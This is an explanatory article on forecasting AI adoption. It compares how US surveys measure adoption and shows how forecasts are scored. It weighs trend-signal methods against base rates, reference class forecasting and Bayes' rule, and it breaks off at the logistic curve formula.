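# Forecasting AI adoption from examples or from base rates

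## What counts as AI adoption, and how forecasts of it are scored

AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence by people or organisations. Economists measure it as a share of firms, workers, work hours or job tasks. Its spread through a population is called diffusion. Governments and companies try to forecast diffusion because its pace affects jobs, training, tax revenue and public services. They disagree about whether to base forecasts on striking recent cases or on the record of earlier technologies.

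In 2021 McDonald's began testing an AI voice system that took customers' orders at about ten drive-throughs around Chicago. This was a showcased pilot, meaning a small trial deployment that gets wide publicity as a sign of what is coming. A trial at ten restaurants can show something about whether the software gets orders right, but it is a poor guide to how many of the chain's 13,000 or so US restaurants would adopt it, at what price and how soon. When McDonald's ended the test in 2024, it had reached a little over 100 restaurants, which is under 1% of the US total.

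Example-led forecasting means inferring a coming trend from notable cases like this one. Trend forecasters call each case a signal, meaning a specific present-day example that they take as early evidence of a wider change. The alternative is to start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Suppose 100 restaurant chains had tried out new ordering technology and ten had later installed it in most branches. The base rate would be 10%, and a forecaster would start there before considering anything special about McDonald's. Those 100 trials are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. Choosing a reference class takes judgement, because trials of voice assistants or of all retail automation would also be defensible and could give quite different rates. Some forecasters who take this approach rely instead on superforecasters,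 people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

Base-rate forecasters also look at the speed of adoption. Successful technologies tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Uptake is slow among a few early users, then climbs steeply, then levels off as the remaining non-users turn out to be hard to persuade or to have no use for the technology. Early on, it is hard to know where the curve will level off, or whether it will climb steeply at all. The curve also depends on what is counted as adoption, which is surprisingly hard to decide for AI.

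### Why there is no single adoption figure

At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI. About 41% of US workers used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared the three surveys behind these numbers.

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau contacts 200,000 firms from a yearly sample of 1.2 million. In late 2025, it received about 20,000 answers each round. Each firm counts once, whatever its size, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

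The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Employed respondents report whether they use generative AI for their job, so the figure excludes older kinds of machine learning, which the Census question includes.

The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives. The survey weights each firm by its number of employees, so a warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot counts toward the 78% if someone at head office uses AI. The figure for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was 54% in the same survey.

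Measured adoption can vary widely depending on what is counted. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. If only the big firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, about 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it. US jobs are also concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with under 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but account for about 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and account for 56% of jobs. Big firms also use AI more.

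Allen thought that this probably explained a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), allows a rough check. It reweighted the Bureau's own survey by employment, which raised the 18% to 32%. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap, so most of the gap seems to have other causes. Allen suggests several but doesn't quantify them. Executives may know more about their firm's tools than whoever fills in the Census form, and 10% to 11% of Census respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. Census respondents may also think the question covers only substantial use. And senior leaders may feel some pressure to report that their firm is using AI.

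Ramp, a corporate spending company, counts a business as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives Ramp's result for September 2026 as "more than half of all businesses". That overstates the result, because the figure of 55.9% describes businesses in Ramp's own transaction sample, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. The Census Bureau found that 23.8% of employer businesses used AI in the two weeks to 20 September. Ramp's method also misses free tools, so it can undercount use among its own customers even if it overstates use in the country.

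Someone who predicted in 2025 that half of US businesses would use AI by autumn 2026 was right on Ramp's measure but off by a factor of two on the Census Bureau's. A forecast of adoption can't really be scored unless it names its measure.

Even naming the measure may not be enough, because the survey question can change. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces two rewordings within a year. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and the reported share was a little under 10% that September. The Bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share almost doubled, according to the trade site TechInformed. A forecast of 18% by December would have looked very accurate because of the new wording, not because of any change in firms' behaviour.

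The later rewording followed an executive order. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The share of firms reporting use has barely changed since the new wording began. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied), a tabulation by the consultancy founder Tyler Kent, shows a rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the last round under the old name, followed by 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two rounds. "Do not know" answers reached 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

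| Measure | What it counts | Late 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Share of firms using AI in the past two weeks | 18% | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers using generative AI for their job | 41% | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of the labour force at firms using AI | 78% | asked once, in November 2025, as of Allen's note |
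| Ramp index | Share of businesses in Ramp's sample paying for AI | – | 55.9% (September 2026) |

### Widespread but shallow

All of these measures treat adoption as yes or no, but the Real-Time Population Survey also measures how much people use the tools. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week grew from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*). Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it grew from 4.1% to 6.3%, and respondents' estimates of the time it saved them grew from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours. These are self-reports, and people are probably not very good at estimating time saved, but the gap between 39% of workers and 6% of hours is much too large to be explained by reporting error. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues,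 2026) reports a similar pattern. In its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours of use a week.

In September 2026 the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey published a finer breakdown of AI use, by task, with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The think tank Equitable Growth published a version as *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The survey asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks according to a Labor Department database, and asked which they performed and which they regularly did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people doing the task used AI for it. That share reached half in fewer than 3% of tasks and never exceeded 70%. Even in occupations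 where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

So a forecaster could accurately say either that AI has reached most occupations or that it is used in about one work hour in sixteen. The share of workers who use AI at least sometimes might level off near 100%, while the share of work hours that involve AI could level off far below that and still represent a very large change in how people work.

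### What AI can do and how widely people use it

Capability is what an AI system can do under some set of conditions. A benchmark or trial can settle a capability forecast, such as that AI will pass a medical exam or take a drive-through order with 95% accuracy. A forecast that a third of clinics will use a medical AI system is about adoption, which also depends on cost, law, habit, liability and whether staff have time to set it up. People often move from capability to adoption without noticing, especially when the example is impressive.

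The St. Louis Fed results give some idea of how inaccurate it can be to predict AI use from capability. Economists often rank occupations by "exposure", a score for how much of the work AI could in principle help with. Some of these scores explained roughly half of the variation in actual use across occupations and tasks, which is a fair argument for paying attention to capability. But some predictions were far off. Exposure alone predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% did. The Fed economists point to sensitive records in that work, and to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in tasks such as prescribing treatment. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double the prediction. Within an occupation, exposure scores did little to identify which workers used AI. Experience mattered more, since people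 who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks.

AI capability can jump in a month while adoption moves by a percentage point or two per quarter. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other, so forecasts of the two need separate scores.

### How to score a forecast

The usual tool for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

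Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong answer every time. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score, so published numbers need checking before anyone compares them.)

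Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gave an 80% chance that the share of workers using generative AI for their job would reach 45% in the second quarter of 2026. The forecaster also gave a 30% chance that the Census Bureau's share of firms using AI would reach 25% by the round ending on 4 October 2026. The workers' share was 45.2%, so the first event happened and the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The firms' share was 24.6%, so the second event did not happen and the squared error is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The Brier score is the average of the two, 0.065.

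Whether 0.065 is a good score depends on the baseline. Forecasting 50% on every question always scores 0.25. Someone who expected little change and forecast 10% on both questions would have scored (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. Analysts often express the comparison as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. Here the skill score is 0.74 against the 50% baseline and 0.84 against the 10% baseline. A skill score above zero means the forecaster did better than the baseline, but two questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

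The choice of baseline matters most when the event is rare, as wide adoption after a pilot may well be. In the earlier invented example, where ten of 100 trials spread, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09. A pundit who scores 0.15 would look excellent next to the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but would still have done worse than someone who knew only the base rate.

That 10% forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur, so about 70% of the things a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Calibration is useful, but saying 10% every time doesn't help distinguish the ten successes from the ninety failures. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

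Many adoption forecasts are single numbers without probabilities. The simple baseline for these is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest measured value will stay the same. Firms' predictions about their own AI use are easy to test because the Census Bureau collects them and later measures actual use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper by researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the two. According to TechInformed, firms in late 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, so a no-change forecast would have been about as accurate. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A no-change forecast based on that quarter's level of about 17.5% would have missed by more than three percentage points.

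Trend extrapolation, which projects a measured series forward at its past rate of growth, is a harder baseline to beat than a forecast of no change, but its accuracy depends on the starting point. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of workers using generative AI for their job at 40.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 9.7 points in a year. Continuing that trend for two quarters gives 45.6%, against an actual 45.2%, while a forecast of no change misses by 4.5 points. In the second quarter of 2025, however, the series had risen only from 33.3% to 35.1% in nine months. Extrapolating from there gives 37.5% for a year later, which is almost 8 points too low, and a forecast of no change is 10 points too low.

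## The case for forecasting from examples

Trend extrapolation needs a series of measurements, and a technology in its first year or two doesn't have one. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the Real-Time Population Survey did not start measuring generative AI use until 2024. Anyone who had to plan before then, such as a school rethinking its homework policy, had little to go on except stories about what particular people and firms were doing, which professional trend forecasters use as evidence.

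### From signals to trends

Forecasting from examples starts with collecting signals. The Institute for the Future (2025), a Californian non-profit that teaches forecasting methods, wants each signal to be "a concrete example of how the world could one day be different", even if the change has reached only one town or company. "Artificial intelligence" is too general to count. One of the institute's examples is Fight Health Insurance, a startup that uses machine learning to help people appeal refused insurance claims. The finder should be able to say who is involved, what is happening, and when, where and why.

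To find signals, the institute suggests searching online for "future of" and a subject, then adding words such as "weird", "surprising" or "leading-edge". Its research director, Jane McGonigal, searched for the future of pets and learned about dinosaur chickens and therapeutic robot cushions. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, defines signals in nearly the same way in *What are signals* and cautions that they are not trends, "although they may become them".

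The forecaster then groups the signals. The marketing author Rohit Bhargava describes an informal way of doing this in *The Norwegian Billionaire*, the opening chapter of his 2018 book on trends. He spent a year tearing articles out of magazines and putting them in a folder, waited some months, and then looked for patterns that other writers had missed. This became an annual list of fifteen trends. The Dutch trend researcher Els Dragt describes a more orderly procedure in *How to Research Trends*. Her readers first spot, select and document signs of change, then cluster them and validate the clusters, and finally decide which trends matter to their organisation and turn them into products or policies. She warns that the book contains "No numbers" and "No science", meaning that it covers qualitative research and leaves out the projection of past data.

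A more elaborate method comes from the Future Today Institute, a consultancy that the futurist Amy Webb founded and later renamed Future Today Strategy Group. The "funnel" in Future Today Institute's *2022 Tech trend* (2022) has seven steps:

1. Settle the question, the time horizon and the stakeholders.
2. Listen for weak signals at the fringe, using as many kinds of source as possible.
3. Look for patterns among them. The institute's checklist, CIPHER, stands for contradictions, inflections, practices, hacks, extremes and rarities.
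4. Ask how each candidate trend bears on the client's industry.
5. Calculate how fast the change is moving and in what direction.
6. Write scenarios of what might follow.
7. "Backcast", which means choosing a preferred future and working backwards to the decisions that would lead there.

The institute says steps 1 to 4 are enough to identify a trend. The speed calculation comes at step 5, so someone can name a trend without having estimated how fast it is moving, or whether it is moving at all. Future Today Strategy Group's *2025 Tech Trends Report* (2025) lists some of the data behind its assessments, including patent filings, investment flows and media coverage. The firm scores groups of signals against "standardized criteria" but doesn't say what the criteria are.

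The last step is to draw implications. The Institute for the Future gives beginners five questions to ask about a signal, including what is driving the change and what the world would be like if the signal "became common and widespread", but none about how likely that is.

Dragt and Bhargava also use "trend" differently than an economist would. For Dragt, it is a change in people's values and needs. When someone asked Bhargava whether 3D printing was a trend, he said that the "Makers Movement", people's desire to make things themselves, was a better candidate. Such trends are hard to check against an adoption survey, because a forecaster who names a trend toward wanting instant answers could be right whether 10% or 60% of workers use chatbots.

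### A trend report on hospital automation

The health care volume of Future Today Institute's *2024 Tech Trends Report* (2024) gives five examples of "Automation of Processes", a trend then in its fifth year on the institute's list. Nuance, a Microsoft company, had released a tool that uses GPT-4 to draft a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Amazon had launched HealthScribe, which does much the same. Microsoft's cloud division was adding a feature that rewrites clinical reports in plain language. OpenLoop had a platform that clinics could adapt to their own workflows. XTend Robotics had developed robots that check patients in, take their vital signs and update their records, "increasing efficiency over 70%".

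The institute concludes from these cases that automation "will save time and preserve limited staff", and it expects greater accuracy and better outcomes for patients. The only drawback it mentions is the upfront cost.

A hospital manager who read this in March 2024 would have found it useful to learn that two of the biggest cloud companies were selling automatic note-taking. But all five cases are products, described roughly as a vendor would describe them. The page mentions no hospital that used one and gives no count of clinics or trial results. It also gives no comparison for the robots' 70%. Two of the five products come from Microsoft, so they are weaker evidence of a broad movement than products from two unrelated companies would be.

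The institute does use numbers elsewhere in the volume, with mixed results. It writes that "widespread adoption of AI" is helping to connect patient records, but the only adoption figure on that page is that fewer than 10% of health care organisations had used AI for more than five years as of 2021. That figure leaves out organisations that had started since 2016, so it can't show whether adoption was widespread. On another page the institute expects the US to have 370 million digital health users in 2024, which is more than the country's population. Presumably the figure counts people once for each service they use.

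It also reports that Mindstrong and Pear Therapeutics, which both sold digital mental health products, failed in 2023. The institute took this as a sign that such products had yet to prove effective or find a working business model. In the next sentence, it writes that large language models "seem destined to fill in the gap" left by a shortage of therapists, though it calls their use highly controversial.

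### What examples are good for

Examples are usually available before statistics. According to Institute for the Future's *What We Do*, signals tend to catch new phenomena "sooner than traditional social science methods". This must be true to some degree, because nobody can write a survey question about a practice they have never heard of. The Census Bureau's original question about AI, for example, was too narrow, and many firms evidently didn't count using ChatGPT for emails and marketing copy until the Bureau broadened it. A few conversations with office managers in 2023 would probably have turned up staff who used it that way.

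An example can also show that something is possible. The Institute for the Future says that a signal "proves that a specific kind of change is possible", which is logically correct for a working case. If somebody claims that software can't take a drive-through order, one restaurant where it does so refutes them. But the proof covers only the conditions of that case, and a pilot may depend on extra staff or on investors willing to cover its losses. A product launch proves much less than a working case, which is a problem for pages like the one on hospital automation.

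Growth curves also leave out what people do with a technology. The St. Louis Fed's figure for laundry and dry-cleaning workers doesn't show why so many of them use AI, but visiting three dry cleaners might.

EDUCAUSE Review's *Five Principles for Thinking Like a Futurist*, by a writer from the Institute for the Future, counts even "an anecdote or personal observation" as a signal. Webb gave one in a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *Trends are not enough*. Her father-in-law, who is in his 80s and owns a Google phone, has stopped searching on Google and asks ChatGPT instead. "I think that tells us that the world is changing," she said. Although he is only one person, his case suggests something a usage rate would not, which is that chatbots can replace search rather than add to it, even for an older person whose phone steers him toward the rival product. How much one such case should change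 a forecast depends on how likely it would be if no wider change were under way.

Drawing the right lesson from a case is harder. Webb recalls that when location apps such as Foursquare and Gowalla were fashionable, people thought the trend was collecting badges for checking in at places. In her view, the real trend was phones and social networks building location into their services. She is judging in hindsight, but someone who had only extrapolated the number of check-ins would also have missed that trend.

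### Whether forecasts need to be accurate

Many futurists think that scoring their work misses its purpose. Andy Hines, who teaches futures studies at the University of Houston, describes this view in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts* (2009). When clients ask about futurists' track record, he writes, futurists often respond first by steering the conversation away from accuracy, because they regard forecasts as tools for stimulating thought. Clients act on a forecast, if at all, around the time they receive it, so how it turns out years later matters little to them. On this view a good forecast makes the client think and then act, whereas a correct one might "just get filed away".

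Webb wrote in her firm's 2025 report that "the goal isn't to get the future right" but to make good decisions now. *A Practical Guide to Using Futures Methods in Health Care* (Mesko, Kristóf and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes foresight as a way to prepare for the future rather than predict it.

Examples can help people prepare. A hospital that has never considered what it would do if half its patients arrived with an AI's diagnosis would probably benefit from spending an afternoon imagining it, whatever the true share turns out to be. Planners also need to think about outcomes that have a 5% chance of happening, and a forecaster who names only the most likely outcome won't help them do that.

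But preparing costs money, and how much to spend on a possibility depends on how likely it is. Hines's test also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A forecast that persuaded a hospital chain to buy fifty machines that patients then ignored would still pass, because it would have stimulated thinking and led to action.

Trend forecasters also write as though accuracy matters, and those who take credit for hits should expect other people to count their misses. "Will save time" is a prediction. In the same letter in which Webb disclaims prediction, she writes that decisions over the next five years "will determine the long-term fate of human civilization", and adds that this isn't hyperbole. In the introduction to *Tech Trends 2026*, Deloitte recalls its prediction that AI would become akin to electricity and says the new edition "proves that hypothesis". Hines himself later graded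 107 of his team's old forecasts and concluded that futurists do better than their reputation.

### Selection

The main objection to forecasting from examples is that the examples are a biased sample. Companies publicise launches but seldom closures, and journalists choose what is new. The forecaster then searches for "weird" and "surprising" and keeps the most interesting results. This is a sensible way to find interesting cases, but it discards the information that would show how often such cases succeed.

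Bhargava came to see his work as "curation" after visiting an Oslo museum that houses Christian Ringnes's collection of about 52,500 miniature liquor bottles. The museum displays roughly a fifth of them in themed rooms, and Bhargava admires how the selection turns clutter into a story. One room has bottles with mice and worms inside. A visitor could not work out what share of all miniature bottles contain a mouse from the ones on display, however skilfully the curator had chosen them.

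Examples alone leave out the denominator, the total number of attempts. Suppose hospitals ran 200 trials of one AI tool and 12 of another, and ten hospitals kept each tool. The success rates are 5% and 83%. If the press covers only the successes, a trend forecaster will have ten good stories about each tool and no way to tell which has the better record. Collecting more stories won't fix this, because they will also cover only successes.

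Survivorship bias occurs when failures drop out of view before anyone counts them. Trend sites often miss failures for a simpler reason, because they write about pilots at launch, before they have had time to fail. TrendWatching's *Skip the wait to see a doctor* and Trend Hunter's *AI-Powered Health Offices* both featured the launch of the CarePod, an AI health kiosk. Its maker closed about a year after unveiling it (Wicklund, 2024, *Forward Falls Flat*).

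Success stories about foresight have the same problem. When asked for a company that had seen change coming or missed it, Webb named Schibsted, a Norwegian newspaper group that started building an online advertising business in the 1990s while other publishers relied on print. Foresight may explain Schibsted's success, but the American newspaper group Knight Ridder bet on electronic news even earlier, with a service called Viewtron, and closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million.

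*Availability* (1973), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes how people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but so are famous and vivid things. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of the 99 people asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group. Showcased AI pilots are also easier to recall, so someone who has read ten articles about AI clinics is likely to overestimate how many there are, even if every article is accurate.

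Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they gave people short descriptions of men from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and others that 30 were. The mix should have greatly changed people's estimates of how likely a given man was to be an engineer, but it had very little effect. When a description contained nothing useful, the typical answer was 50% regardless of the mix. People used the mix correctly only when they had no description.

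In the same way, an AI system that takes drive-through orders resembles the early cash machine, which makes wide adoption feel likely and draws attention away from how many similar systems were never widely adopted. The effect isn't universal. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, found that people gave base rates more weight when they drew the descriptions at random themselves. But trend reports rarely include a base rate that readers could use.

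Scenarios have a related weakness, because added detail can make a story more believable even though it makes the story less likely. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the second group's average estimate was about three times as high.

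Press coverage leaves out most failures, so even a reader with perfect memory and logic would get the wrong success rate from it. Training forecasters to resist these biases therefore wouldn't be enough.

### How far the replies go

Trend forecasters know about much of this. Bhargava compares individual stories to eggs and flour that have not yet been made into a cake. Future Today Strategy Group warns clients not to mistake "buzzy headlines or viral tech fads" for trends, and Dragt has a step for validating clusters. Finding more stories that fit is weak validation. A measured share that has risen for three years is much stronger, but a forecaster who has that data is extrapolating a trend and no longer needs the examples.

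Structured scanning is a better answer. ESPAS, the European Union's foresight network, defines horizon scanning in its *Signal Cards* as a systematic search for early signs of developments at the margins of current thinking. In medicine, according to Mesko and colleagues, scanners search databases and published literature and consult expert panels. In one project, biomedical engineers combined such sources to find remote monitoring tools for national assessment and recommended actions to the UK's Department of Health and Social Care. Another project developed an international tool for identifying medical devices early in their life cycle.

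This answers part of the objection. Someone who reviews every device at a certain stage of testing will see the dull and unpublicized ones too, and can count them. But someone has to check later how many of them spread, and people mostly scan horizons for early warning. Mesko and colleagues write that futures methods have proven their efficacy in other industries, but the health care studies they describe end in lists, scenarios or points of agreement, and nobody in those studies compares the result with what happened afterwards. They explain that nobody can test a future scenario in the present, which is true, but people can still test it later. They also acknowledge confirmation bias and groupthink in these exercises, and the risk that people start to treat one prominent scenario as a forecast.

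Some forecasters check their past predictions. The Medical Futurist's *Top 10 Healthcare Technology Trends To Watch In 2025* reviews earlier picks before making new ones. The author judged the pick of AI digital twins "On target but not for the purpose I had in mind." The author was right to check, though an outside judge might have called that a miss.

Webb has since changed her method. In March 2026 she held a mock funeral for her annual trends report, arguing that a static report is out of date as soon as it comes out. Future Today Strategy Group's *Convergence Outlook* still calls trends essential but emphasizes "convergences", in which technologies, regulation, capital and politics combine to change a whole system. This fixes a weakness of trend lists, since adoption depends on law and money as well as on technology. It doesn't fix the selection problem, because the forecasts still rely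 on the same kind of evidence. It may also make the problem with detailed scenarios worse. A forecast that needs four developments to coincide can't be more likely than the least likely of the four, even if they reinforce one another.

An easy improvement would be to keep old signals and check on them later. The Institute for the Future runs an online database called Future Factors, where members can add a signal in about thirty seconds by pasting in a link, tagging it and noting what it suggests about the future. If the database also had a field for a review date, its users could count after five years how many signals had spread, how many had stayed small and how many had disappeared. A forecaster assessing a new AI pilot could then start from what happened to the most similar pilots.

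## The case for forecasting from base rates and past growth

Psychologists call forecasting from a base rate the outside view. People more naturally take the inside view, looking at the case itself, with its plan, staff and likely obstacles, and imagining how it will unfold.

Kahneman saw the difference while he was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg tells the story in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought the current team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools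 rarely used the curriculum.

The expert already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own guess. Kahneman has since written in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the more pessimistic forecast was "surely a fluke" and shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. A single story is weak evidence for any method.

### The outside view in experiments

Experiments provide better evidence. In one that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students rated how well they would do compared with others in their major, and on average they expected to beat 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower. That is still too high, but the only difference was that these students had to think about a comparison group before they answered.

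The experiment with engineers and lawyers was one of several in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). In another, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent and tidy, wrote mechanically, liked corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. They ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group had guessed that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though they were told it came from projective personality tests and estimated that predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

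In a follow-up, the researchers told one group that students' predictions from similar sketches were right 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident in its answers, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. Readers of a trend report may respond similarly to a warning that "it's early days", becoming less sure of the forecast without moving it toward what usually happens.

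Kahneman and Tversky's rule is that the weight given to the details of a case should depend on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. A forecaster should use only the base rate if the details predict nothing, only the details if they predict perfectly, and a mix of the two in most cases, which fall in between. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. The guess should start at the average for women in her city and go up if her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team.

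Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that managers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they are anchored on plans and scenarios. Scenarios are also one of the main products of trend forecasting.

### Railways, roads and a tram

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of comparable finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In Flyvbjerg's data on 172 finished road projects, half went over budget by no more than 15%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32% to the estimate.

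His figures on passengers are closer to the problem of AI adoption than his figures on costs, because a railway planner has to forecast how many people will use a service that doesn't exist yet. On average, actual traffic was 51% below the forecast, and 84% of the forecasts were off by more than 20% in either direction. The forecasts hadn't improved over the 30 years his data covered. A planner who halved every rail forecast would have removed nearly all of the average error in the sample without knowing anything about the individual lines, though many single forecasts would still have been badly wrong.

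The method was first used in practice in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup instead applied the figures for past rail projects and estimated that the project would have an even chance of staying within a budget of £357 million and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million.

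*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tested whether the method worked once the UK government made it compulsory in 2003. Across 39 large transport projects approved afterwards, the average cost overrun was 5%. An earlier Treasury review of 50 large public projects had found an average of 38%. The UK aimed for half of its projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. Of 68 projects in the United States, which hadn't adopted the method, 53% finished within budget, against a target of 70%.

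This is good evidence that the method corrects a general bias, though it probably overstates the improvement. The two British groups contained different kinds of project, and Park had no data on cancelled projects. Adding money to the budget at the start also shrinks overruns automatically. The method didn't make individual projects predictable. One British project still ran 176% over budget, and results varied more widely in the UK than in the US.

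Flyvbjerg attributes the original errors partly to honest optimism and partly to "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters skew their estimates to win funding. Companies that announce AI pilots have a similar motive. A reference class helps with both problems because it relies on what happened to earlier projects. But a promoter who knows that officials will add 40% can still lower the first estimate further.

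The method works best where there are many similar past projects. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. For roads, for example, the British guidance recommends adding 15% or 32% to cost estimates, depending on how much risk the government will accept. For IT systems, the category nearest to AI, the range is 10% to 200% and is not based on a distribution of past results. An official budgeting for an AI system can't do much with a range that wide.

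### What one showcased pilot is worth

Base rates and examples don't have to compete. Bayes' rule combines them, and Kahneman and Tversky used it to work out what their subjects should have answered. It is simplest in terms of odds:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the outcome will happen, divided by how often it appears when the outcome won't happen.

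Suppose that 5% of pilots scale, or go on to wide use, and that 60% of those get publicity, compared with 30% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they are generous about how well publicity predicts success, since they assume that journalists and companies are twice as likely to promote a pilot that will scale. Out of 1,000 pilots, 50 will scale, and 30 of those get publicity. Of the 950 that won't scale, 285 get publicity. So a reader will hear about 315 pilots, of which 30, or about 9.5%, will scale, compared with 5% of all pilots.

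Publicity has nearly doubled the chance that the pilot will scale, but it is still more than 90% likely not to. The base rate matters more than the publicity here. The same publicity would raise the chance to 46% if 30% of pilots scaled, but only to about 4% if 2% did. A reader who knows only that a pilot was in the news can't tell which base rate applies.

Publicity may not be a good sign. A startup short of customers has more reason to seek press coverage than one busy installing its product. If 20% of future successes and 30% of future failures got publicity, learning that a startup had received it would lower the estimated chance of success from 5% to 3.4%. Additional articles about the same launch add almost no evidence, because once one outlet has covered it, others are likely to follow whether or not the product is good.

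An example is strong evidence when failed projects rarely produce anything like it. A customer that pays for more sites out of its ordinary budget, a year after the subsidy ended, would be much better evidence than a launch. Suppose half of the pilots that will scale get an expansion like this, and 5% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the chance that the pilot will scale rises from 5% to 34%. If the pilot was also publicised, and publicity and expansion are independent within each group, the ratio doubles to 20 and the chance is 51%. Moving a 5% chance to even odds takes a ratio of 19, so single cases seldom justify a confident forecast.

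The likelihood ratio compares how often a signal appears in pilots that succeeded with how often it appears in pilots that failed. Both are base rates, and a forecaster who calls a signal "strong" without records of how past pilots ended is guessing at them.

### Curves for the speed of adoption

A success rate doesn't give the timing. For that, forecasters fit a curve, and the simplest S-shaped one is the logistic:

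A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

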